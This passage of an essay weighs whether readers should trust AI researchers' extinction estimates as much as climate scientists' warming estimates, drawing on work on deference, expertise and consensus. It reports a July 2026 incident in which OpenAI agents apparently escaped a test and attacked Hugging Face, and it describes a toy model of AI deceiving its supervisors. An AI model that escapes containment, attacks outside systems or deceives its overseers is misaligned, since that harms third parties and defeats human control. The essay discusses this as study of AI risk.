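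Similarly, someone who accepts the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity can't consistently expect a doubling of carbon dioxide to eventually cause only 1°C of warming. But accepting an estimate doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Someone can accept a 5% chance of extinction from AI and still oppose a pause in development if they think a pause would fail or make matters worse.

### Full deference to two groups

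Someone who wants to trust the experts on AI has at least two groups to consider, AI specialists and superforecasters. She might plan to adopt either group's figure if she hears only that one, and to average the two if she hears both. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) that no coherent person can have this plan unless she is certain that the two groups will agree.

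Suppose, for example, that each group will report either 1% or 5%, and the superforecasters have said 1%. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the specialists will say 5%, in which case she will average the two figures to get 3%. Her credence now should therefore be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. But if she fully defers to the superforecasters, it should be 1%. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the general problem in his blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters*: when one expert gives an unusually low figure, the other is more likely to be above it than below it, so the possibility of disagreement raises the average.

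Changing the method of averaging does not help. *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024) extends the result to every rule that puts the combined figure strictly between two differing forecasts, assuming that each expert has a finite number of possible forecasts. This includes averaging log-odds with a weight between 0 and 1. In the example, equal weights in log-odds would give about 2.2% instead of 3% when the groups disagree, so the reader's estimate would still be above 1%.

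How far she must fall short of full deference depends on how often the experts disagree. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the two experts give different forecasts only 4% of the time. She can then defer completely to one, and her credence after hearing the other will be within 0.2 percentage points of his forecast. In another example they always disagree, and her credence after hearing one of them differs from his forecast by about 13 points. AI specialists and superforecasters give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of eight, so deferring to both groups would involve a substantial conflict.

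Gallow suggests that someone who trusts two experts could decide not to defer fully to either one individually, or could rank them and let one overrule the other. Schwarz prefers to give up the fixed rule for combining the experts' opinions, because how to interpret a disagreement depends on what each expert knows. He also points out that agreement can be stronger evidence than either opinion alone. If two investigators have examined different evidence and each is 80% sure that Jones committed the crime, someone who learns this may reasonably be more than 80% sure.

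But a rule that automatically makes the combined estimate more extreme when experts agree can give badly wrong results for small probabilities. Wroński and Gyenis consider one that in effect multiplies the two experts' odds. The rule lets you fully trust both experts in some cases but neither in others. If two groups each gave a 5% chance of extinction from AI, it would combine their estimates into about 0.28%. It treats 50% as the neutral point, so it counts each 5% as strong evidence of safety, even if both groups started at 0.1% and raised their estimates because of evidence they found.

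Gallow's result applies only to experts who forecast the same thing. Climate scientists and AI researchers answer different questions, so a reader can defer fully to both, or to only one, without conflicting with it. The result also covers only the plans she makes before hearing everyone's forecasts. Once she knows that one group puts the risk from AI at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%, she can coherently settle on 1%. But if she trusts both groups on AI, she can't coherently plan to believe whatever the experts say, and has to decide whom to trust less.

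### More evidence or better judgement

That decision depends partly on what the experts are supposed to be good at. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguishes a database expert, who has more evidence than you, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what the evidence supports. A neighbour who has just come in from the garden is a database expert on whether it is raining. A radiologist looking at a scan with her patient is an analyst expert, because only she can read it.

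You have no reason to keep deferring to a database expert once he has shared everything he knows, but an analyst's opinion still counts after you have seen all her evidence. You may also have evidence that she lacks. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that if you completely defer to an adviser's judgement, you should believe roughly what you expect she would believe if she had that evidence too.

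Climate scientists usually have more evidence than a layperson and are better at weighing it. AI researchers inside the companies have evidence that outsiders lack, such as unpublished test results, but it bears more on what AI systems can do than on whether they will kill everyone. Superforecasters claim no special evidence about AI, and the case for trusting them is that they judge probabilities well. Scott Alexander held back because he found their arguments poor. That is a good reason to stop treating them as better informed, but if they are better than he is at weighing arguments, his low opinion of theirs might be the mistake that deference is meant to correct.

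The tournament's participants faced the same problem with one another. They still disagreed after months of discussion, and a lack of shared evidence can't easily explain that. It is more likely that each group doubted the other's judgement. A reader who sides with one group is also deciding which has better judgement, even if she thinks she is only following the better informed.

Experts may also doubt themselves, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if she is less than certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. Under the standard principle of full deference, if you suppose the expert has certain opinions, you should adopt all of them. You can't do this with a modest expert. If she is only 70% sure that her opinions are the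 expert ones, you disagree with her as soon as you suppose that they are, because you are then 100% sure of it.

An earlier repair was to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Under it, someone undecided between two possibilities could count as deferring to a person who always gives the true one only a 20% chance, even though he would lose money by betting as she advised. Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to someone when you prefer to make any decision with her opinions rather than your own, much as you might give someone power of attorney. For estimates, this means that if you learn that the expert's figure is at least some value, yours should also be at least that value, and likewise for "at most".

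This allows a person to defer without copying every number. The post *local trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75% but whose choices you would still do well to rely on. Similarly, suppose an expert is equally likely to report an extinction risk of 1%, 5% or 10%, and your own estimates after hearing these would be 1%, 4% and 12% respectively. You would discount her 5% slightly, but if you learnt only that her figure was 5% or more, your estimate would be 8%, the average of 4% and 12%. You would therefore do better letting her decide on any safety measure whose value depends on the risk than deciding now by yourself.

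You can't discount the expert's highest figure in the same way. If 10% is the most she could report and you would respond with 3%, you should not let her decide about a measure that is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, because she might adopt it when you think it a waste. The log-odds rule with any weight below 1 moves her figures towards yours, so it causes this problem at one or both ends of her range. So the reader who goes from 0.1% to 2.3% on hearing the experts' 5% may not be deferring to them in this stricter sense, though she has given them a lot of weight and is still coherent.

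Dorst and colleagues also distinguish deferring to someone on every question (global deference) from deferring only on certain questions (local deference). You defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A reader can likewise defer to AI researchers about what AI will be able to do next year, but not about extinction. She isn't evading the parity argument, because she would treat a climate scientist who predicts the next election the same way.

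### Differences invented after the fact

Any two fields differ in many ways, so someone who wants to keep trusting one and distrusting the other can always find a difference to cite. The reader says that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, the climate sceptic says that governments pay for climate research, and the vaccine refuser says that drug companies profit from vaccines. If each of these differences is enough to justify distrust, then requiring consistency doesn't rule out any pattern of trust.

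*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) discusses an argument by Mackor about guilty defendants, who have every reason to make up an innocent explanation for as much of the known evidence as possible. Such an explanation can fit that evidence very well but is unlikely to predict evidence that turns up later, so a successful prediction counts for more than a good fit afterwards. Similarly, a reader can better defend her pattern of trust if she says what would make her distrust a field before she looks at the fields.

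She should also apply her criterion to every hazard, not just the two in dispute. Suppose an irrelevant criterion sorts fields into trusted and distrusted as if by tossing a coin. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it puts climate science among the trusted fields and AI research among the distrusted ones, so someone who tries twenty such criteria is almost certain to find one that does. If the criterion must also match her views on nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, the chance falls to 1 in 32. Even then, she has a 47% chance of finding a match in twenty attempts. Checking more hazards makes a lucky fit less likely, but she still needs to state the criterion in advance, because otherwise nobody knows how many she tried.

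If she applies a criterion honestly, she will usually have to give up some estimates she would rather keep. An exception for unprecedented events, for instance, would make her discount the superforecasters' low figure for AI, the AI researchers' higher one, and John Halstead's low figure for direct extinction from climate change. She would then have only her own starting credence for each risk, and would need a reason for it that doesn't depend on the reassuring numbers. A criterion such as "distrust forecasts from Californian technology companies" wouldn't make her give up any estimates for the other hazards, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It also gives her no reason to discount the academics who gave similar estimates.

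Most people already know roughly what each group of experts says, so they can't really choose a criterion for trust without knowing which experts it will favor. But they can commit in advance to how new evidence would change their trust. Suppose someone said in 2022 that she discounted AI experts because they always overestimate progress. That was a prediction, and the tournament's 2025 accuracy check contradicted it, because the experts had underestimated progress on difficult AI tests. She should then give them more weight or admit that this was not her reason. If she immediately finds another reason and keeps exactly the same weight, she was probably judging the experts by their conclusion.

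The online post *tools for deferring gracefully* advises people to say openly when they are deferring to someone, and not to invent another reason. If a reader dismisses AI risk because her friends do, saying so would be more honest than complaining about response rates, and others could then ask what her friends know.

A criterion that passes the test may still be a bad one. Someone could announce in advance that they will trust only experts born in odd-numbered years, then apply this rule to every hazard. They would be consistent, and their credences could be coherent, but an expert's birth year has nothing to do with whether the expert is right. A defence of unequal trust must also identify a difference between fields that affects how reliable their estimates are.

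## What makes one field's risk estimates more reliable than another's?

Experts' estimates deserve more trust when the experts regularly find out whether they were right, when they can test their models against data, and when separate lines of evidence lead to the same answer. They deserve less when money or the kind of people the field attracts would have produced that answer whatever the evidence. Estimates of asteroid impacts and of warming from carbon dioxide do well on most of these tests. Estimates that AI will cause extinction or that warming will make civilisation collapse do badly. A reader therefore has good grounds for trusting climate scientists about warming more than AI researchers about extinction, but this doesn't show that the risk from AI is close to zero.

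### Feedback

Whether experts know better than laypeople depends on the task as much as on the expert. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why some psychologists admired expertise and others distrusted it. The admirers had mostly studied fields such as physics, while the doubters had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology. Shanteau found skill among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The skilled groups tend to face similar, fairly predictable problems repeatedly and to learn how their judgements turned out.

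Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' mistakes and Gary Klein had spent his studying their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions only under two conditions. There must be stable links between what an expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those links. Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

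Practice does not help if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined such patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Feedback can mislead in the opposite way when people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, because the person who gave the warning may then look wrong.

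Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud. An AI researcher learns within days or weeks whether a new training method works, but has never had feedback on whether AI will kill everyone. Kahneman and Klein warn that success at short-term tasks can make people overconfident about long-term ones, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of the probability of doom with the view of another prominent AI researcher, Yann LeCun, that it is effectively zero, and how sure each man feels is almost no evidence of who is right.

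### Tested models

Researchers with a well-tested theory can estimate the probability of an outcome they have never seen. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain how researchers use these to estimate the frequency of large ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose impacts releasing 1 unit of energy happen once a year, 10 units once every 8 years, and 100 units once every 64 years. If the pattern continues, an impact of a million units will happen about once every 262,000 years. Researchers then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. They know much less about how many people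 would survive the famine, because that depends on food stocks and on how governments behave.

Climate scientists also check their models by comparing simulated temperature, rainfall and radiation with measured values. A good match with past observations is not conclusive, because modellers adjust some parameters to get one, and a model that fits old data too closely may predict new data badly. *Expert judgment in climate science* (Majszak and Jebeile, 2023) shows that many modelling choices depend on the modellers' judgement, such as how to represent processes too small for the model to simulate directly, and which observations the model should match best.

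Judgement matters even more where the models are weak. Scientists have used it to estimate the chance that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet will collapse, and to rank tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes drastically). Majszak and Jebeile defend this practice because an expert can combine model results, records of ancient climates and theory, which no single model does. But they also argue that expert judgement depends partly on intuition and values, and that it is hard to trace how an expert reached it. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, intuitions about an ice sheet that nobody has seen collapse deserve less trust than a forecast of average temperature. A reader who trusts climate models should therefore check whether a given figure came from a model or from expert judgement.

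### Agreement by separate routes

Expert agreement is good evidence for a claim only if the experts would have been unlikely to agree had the claim been false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller uses this case to show how unrelated causes can support the same mistake. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused ulcers, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

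Experts can also agree for the sake of appearances. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of radiation, although they disagreed strongly about how much was safe. Miller, drawing on the work of John Beatty, says they hid their differences partly because they feared physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

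Miller proposes three conditions under which knowledge is probably the best explanation of a consensus. The experts must accept the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, and the experts must be socially diverse. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. He doesn't require the experts to form their opinions independently, because people who divide up the work and criticise one another often reach better answers than people who work alone. But if a thousand people just repeat what a guru told them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word.

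The consensus that humans are warming the planet meets these conditions well. Physical theory, temperature records and evidence from ancient climates support it, and the scientists who accept it work in many countries and institutions. According to Robinson Meyer, even Exxon's own scientists saw the danger early on. Estimates of extinction from AI don't meet the conditions, because experts haven't reached a consensus. AI researchers may not even share the basic concepts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Severin Field's survey found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

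A survey median is an even weaker substitute for consensus than it appears. Miller discusses Steve Fuller's argument that agreement in an opinion poll can be accidental, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way and can change the result by rewording it. The AI Impacts surveys have this problem with the word "disempowerment".

### Incentives and who enters the field

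Developers profit from AI, so they have reason to play down its dangers, though critics suspect them of using talk of extinction as advertising. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have mentioned probabilities of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. They may not believe the numbers, or each may believe that a less careful rival would build the technology if he stopped. Their behaviour fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence about the risk.

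Safety researchers benefit from alarm because their funding depends on other people's concern. Climate scientists receive grants to study warming, while fossil fuel companies profit from doubt about it. Citing only one of these interests is selective. The most useful testimony comes from people who would gain by reaching the opposite conclusion, such as an oil company's scientist who reports warming. An AI company's safety researcher is a less clear case, since the company pays her salary but her job exists because of the danger.

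Experts may also hold different opinions from other people before they begin their research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, and that people who think a technology is that powerful will readily believe it could do terrible harm. They add that a high estimate of the danger has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They suspect a similar bias among skilled forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. If they are right, even the superforecasters' low figure for AI may be too high. But people who think AI is terribly dangerous may refuse to build it, which would leave AI companies with employees who are less worried about it.

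Such effects are hard to measure, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large they can be. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for human extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI probably explain part of the gap. The audience also chose to attend, and people who choose a career in a subject may be just as unrepresentative.

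Bias in who enters a field matters less when outcomes can correct their estimates. If most election forecasters favoured the party in power, a few elections would expose the bias in their forecasts. A young environmentalist can go into climate science hoping to prove that warming is severe, but her hopes will not change the temperature readings. An AI safety researcher who starts out estimating a 30% chance of extinction can keep that estimate for her whole career without any outcome proving her wrong, and so can a sceptic who starts out at 0.01%.

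### What a layperson can check

Most readers can't apply these tests by studying the research themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who won't become an expert can choose between experts who disagree. He compares the novice to a juror deciding which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, if your eyes are shut while a man describes passing traffic, you have some reason to believe him, but you lose that reason if you learn that he is blindfolded.

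Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer their rivals
- how many other experts agree with each side
- assessments of the experts by others, including their formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

Experts' qualifications do little to settle whether AI could cause human extinction, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and disagree about the risk. Comparing their arguments may help, but some philosophers object that a novice would need expertise to tell a good answer from a fluent one. Alvin Goldman also warns against simply counting how many experts hold a view, since an expert who would have agreed with the others whether or not they were right adds no evidence.

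A field's past record is the easiest sign of reliability to check, since anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But AI experts' record does not yet cover the most important questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that forecasters have no record of success at predicting artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) because, by its account, nobody has built it yet. It cites Armstrong and Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from non-experts' or from past predictions that had failed. It adds that there is no evidence on how to weigh technical knowledge against forecasting skill.

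Goldman's definition requires an expert to know more truths about a subject than most people do, and also to know a substantial number of them. Someone who knows only slightly more than a badly misinformed public is therefore not an expert. AI researchers may understand the risk of extinction from AI better than anyone else and still not know enough to meet this standard. In that case nobody is an expert on the question, including the superforecasters.

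### The tests applied to the main hazards

The table applies the tests to each hazard, with separate rows for some of the questions people ask about climate change and AI. The ratings are rough, particularly in the last column, where there is little direct evidence.

| Estimate | Feedback | Tested models | Separate lines of evidence | Incentives | Who enters the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Good: many small impacts | Good: frequency falls regularly with size | Good: observed impacts, craters and physics | Weak: little money depends on the answer | Little effect: outsiders can check the counts |
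| Climate physics | Good: new measurements every year | Good: modellers compare results with observations | Good: theory, measurements and ancient climates | Strong on both sides, but rivals can check the data | Some effect, which data can correct |
| Climate damage | Partial: harm from present weather, none from 4°C | Partial: models omit conflict | Poor: methods give losses of about 5% or 25% at 4°C | Strong: the answer affects energy policy | Some effect: economists and natural scientists assume different things |
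| Collapse from warming | Almost none | None | Poor: a few disputed historical cases | Mixed: some gain from alarm, others from doubt | Unclear: few people have estimated it |
| Nuclear war | Little: one war and some close calls | Good for explosions, poor for leaders' decisions | Partial: history, military plans and physics | Strong: governments, arms makers and campaigners | Probably some effect |
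| Engineered pandemics | Little: mostly natural outbreaks | Partial: spread of disease, but not attackers' choices | Partial: secrecy limits checking | Mixed: laboratories and biosecurity groups | Probably some effect |
| AI capabilities | Good: frequent test results | Partial: trends that may not continue | Partial: many tests, often of similar skills | Strong: developers profit from impressive results | Some effect, which tests can correct |
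| AI extinction | None | None | Poor: mostly shared arguments | Strong in both directions | Probably a large effect |

Expertise on climate change varies in reliability, much as expertise on AI does. Climate physics passes nearly every test. Research on the damage from warming passes some, because economists can observe how hot years affect harvests and incomes, but they have to extrapolate to a world nobody has experienced. Estimates of the risk of societal collapse depend on how governments and armies would react to such a world, so they belong with the long-range political forecasts that Kahneman and Klein consider close to worthless. Benjamin Hilton's estimate of the indirect existential risk from climate change is of this kind. His estimate of the direct risk is more reliable because it starts from physical limits on how hot the planet could become.

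Researchers understand the physics of nuclear weapons far better than the behaviour of the people who might use them. The policy analyst James Acton has compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting a present-day American election from the results of elections held before 1804. For engineered pandemics, researchers can test models of how a disease spreads against past outbreaks, but they can learn little from those outbreaks about whether someone will try to design a far worse disease, or will succeed. A reader who rejects AI extinction estimates for lack of feedback should be almost as wary of experts' estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

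### The case against AI extinction estimates

The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that people who warn about AI have not produced a single model of how it would end the world. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him from an interview on the EconTalk podcast. He said that anyone worried about COVID or climate change can find many models to judge and test against data. He invited those worried about AI to "join the discourse of science" by showing their models and assumptions.

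Cowen is right that climate scientists have tested their models much more thoroughly, but they have tested predictions of quantities such as temperature, and he compares these with predictions of human extinction. A fair comparison would match climate physics with AI capabilities, which researchers also measure and extrapolate, or extinction from warming with extinction from AI. Nobody has tested a model of extinction from either cause against data.

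Replies to the forum post mention two attempts to meet Cowen's challenge. One commenter had built a simple simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once their ability to deceive exceeds people's ability to supervise them. He sent it to Cowen, and by his account they agreed that it was interesting but not evidence. Another commenter mentioned a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Four steps at 50% each give a final probability of about 6%, while four at 20% each give 0.16%. The commenter also doubted that a chain of necessary steps suits a danger that might arise in several ways.

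*The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and builds the risk of AI doom into a model of economic growth. It breaks the risk into four component probabilities, but its authors knew of no survey that had asked experts for them, so the inputs are still guesses. A third commenter thought that mathematics at this stage would be worse than nothing, because it would make ignorance look like knowledge. That seems too harsh if the modeller states her assumptions clearly, since others can then see which step they disagree with.

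Narayanan and Kapoor make a more thorough case than Cowen. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by showing a good record of personal judgement. A car insurer can use past accidents. Its estimate might change by perhaps 20% if it chose different drivers for comparison, but it would still be accurate enough for the insurer's business. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have drawn comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

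As for theory, some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation the human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumptions are much shakier than those behind asteroid estimates, and point out that the calculation doesn't address loss of control. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to guess. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of superforecasters gave at least 1%, while another quarter gave a figure so small that it looked like zero on a graph. Participants' written explanations seldom used quantitative models, especially for what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

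Defenders of forecasting reply that people can estimate the probability of events without an obvious precedent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022, and 70% two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were confidently predicting that it wouldn't happen. A number is also more precise than "unlikely", and it lets others see how a forecaster's opinion changes. This is a good reply to people who think unique events can't have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. The Ukraine forecast is also only one selected success, and forecasters could learn from many earlier invasions. A published probability of extinction may help people discuss the risk and still be inaccurate.

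A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out another difference from climate change. Scientists can estimate how much the planet would warm if nobody tried to prevent it. It is harder to say what AI companies would do if they took no precautions, because making a system obey its users is also part of making a product that sells. One forecaster might assume today's precautions while another assumes much better ones, so they could give different numbers without disagreeing about AI. Surveys could reduce this problem by stating which precautions to assume.

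### Why overestimates of rare events are hard to detect

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why forecasters' records would not reveal who overestimates rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the correct probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

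F is the better forecaster, but his forecasts differ from G's on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. If ε is G's lowest forecast, then under the squared penalty described earlier, G's average penalty per event is ε³/3 higher than F's, or about 0.0000003 when ε = 0.01. Luck affects their scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is −ln of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

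These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events and so have different luck. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. We could also ignore the total score and look only at the rare events. Suppose G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events, each of which really has a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, at least one of them would have a 95% chance of happening. If none happens, that is good evidence that G overestimates such events. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

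Their conclusion still holds for extinction, because nobody can collect 300 comparable cases, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods may be wrong about AI. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, either. The tournament tried to avoid the long wait by rewarding people for predicting one another's answers. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament can start from the published results. Their estimates might then move closer together without new evidence, which is the kind of agreement Miller's conditions are meant to exclude.

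They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has reason to choose a number near the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.0001%. The middle figure is 0.1%, but her best forecast under the rule is the average, about 3.4%. But her credence should also equal that average, so the forecast isn't an exaggeration. Someone who is very unsure about a small risk can be right to have a credence well above her middle estimate.

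### Why distrust doesn't justify near-zero credence

A broken thermometer's reading of 40°C is no reason to believe that the patient has a fever, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that she is well. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of making this mistake about AI, by arguing that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. Cowen had written on his blog that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, that extinction is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that "we should take the plunge".

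Cowen may mean, Alexander suggests, that things rarely kill humanity, so we should expect safety unless there is strong evidence of danger. Alexander replies that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, the fact that no starship had ever killed anyone would not make people feel safe. The rate of extinction is about 0% if we count the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, but about 100% if we count about a dozen more intelligent human-like species and assume that each wiped out its predecessor. Neither comparison gives a reliable rate for AI, and the second is especially doubtful because some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors.

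Cowen also can't get a low probability by listing a hundred possible futures and giving each an equal chance, because someone could then lower the risk from the starship just by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. Alexander also rejects the rule that anything without evidence has a probability of zero. He says that early in the COVID pandemic, some doctors treated the lack of studies on whether the virus could spread between people as a reason to think it couldn't.

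Alexander then goes too far in the other direction when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Total ignorance doesn't determine any particular probability, so anyone defending either 0.001% or 33% has to give reasons, such as how easily people could correct a dangerous AI or how quickly it might act.

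A reader who rejects the experts' figure is left with the credence she already had, and she can't use their unreliability to support it. A very low credence also requires more confidence than it may seem to. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the importance of such errors. The possibility of such errors applies to John Halstead's low estimates for climate change as much as to low estimates for AI.

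Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify its reasons before it restricts people's freedom. They don't claim that the risk from AI is zero, and they accept that private decision-makers may find forecasts useful. An individual's credence restricts nobody, so she may base it on evidence too weak to support a law. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asks why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high. The same reader objects to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, given how little they think anyone can know about that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it is sometimes easier to tell whether a policy raises a risk than to say how large the risk is. For example, we know from many crashes that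 seat belts save lives, even if we don't know any particular driver's chance of a crash. However, there is no comparable record for AI policy.

### AI incidents in 2026

AI researchers are beginning to get some feedback on loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and in August METR and OpenAI published reports on the episode. Researchers can now compare the episode with earlier predictions and examine which safeguards failed. The idea that AI agents might break out of a test and do harm outside it is no longer pure speculation. Anyone who said existing systems could not do this should trust their own judgement less.

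But researchers cannot use such incidents to check whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%. Both figures are compatible with an AI system sometimes escaping from a test, because the disagreement is largely about what would happen afterwards. Nobody has observed the steps that would lead from an escape to extinction. Researchers could not calculate a rate from the number of incidents either, unless they also knew how many tests had ended safely and how many escapes had gone unnoticed. A company that looks harder for bad behaviour may report more of it even while its systems are becoming safer.

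Readers may also disagree about whether the July attack is evidence that AI will cause extinction. A reader who thinks such an attack is more likely if AI will cause extinction should raise her credence that it will. Another, who expects companies to learn from early failures, might think the attack equally likely either way and leave her credence unchanged. Similarly, one person can treat nuclear close calls as evidence that war nearly happened, and another as evidence that the safeguards worked.

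## Do people choose experts by their conclusions?

People often judge experts partly by what the experts conclude. In the best-known experiment on this, researchers kept a scientist's strong credentials the same but varied his position. Americans with different values disagreed about whether he was an expert, depending on which position he was given. So a reader may have sound reasons for trusting climate scientists more than AI researchers, but have looked for them only because she disliked one group's message. Judging experts by their conclusions isn't necessarily biased, though, because it can be reasonable to think less of someone who says something implausible.

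### One scientist, two positions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, surveyed about 1,500 American adults. Participants imagined that a friend planned to read a book on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed-handgun laws, and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Each book's fictional author had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Participants also read an excerpt from the book, which was randomly assigned to describe the risk as high or low.

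The researchers compared people who favour social hierarchy and freedom from regulation (hierarchical individualists) with people who favour equality and collective responsibility (egalitarian communitarians). When the climate author warned of high risk, the hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than the egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than the hierarchical individualists to call him one. On nuclear waste and handguns, both groups were also more likely to call the author an expert when his position suited their values.

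Kahan and his co-authors think this helps explain why people disagree about what most scientists believe. Someone who doesn't recognise scientists she disagrees with as experts will leave them out when she counts expert opinion. But suppose 97 of 100 scientists warn of a danger, and she recognises as experts a quarter of those who warn and nine tenths of those who don't. She will count about 24 on one side and three on the other, which is still roughly 90% agreement. A bias this strong can't make a near-unanimous field look evenly split unless she also hears from disproportionately many dissenters.

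### Later tests

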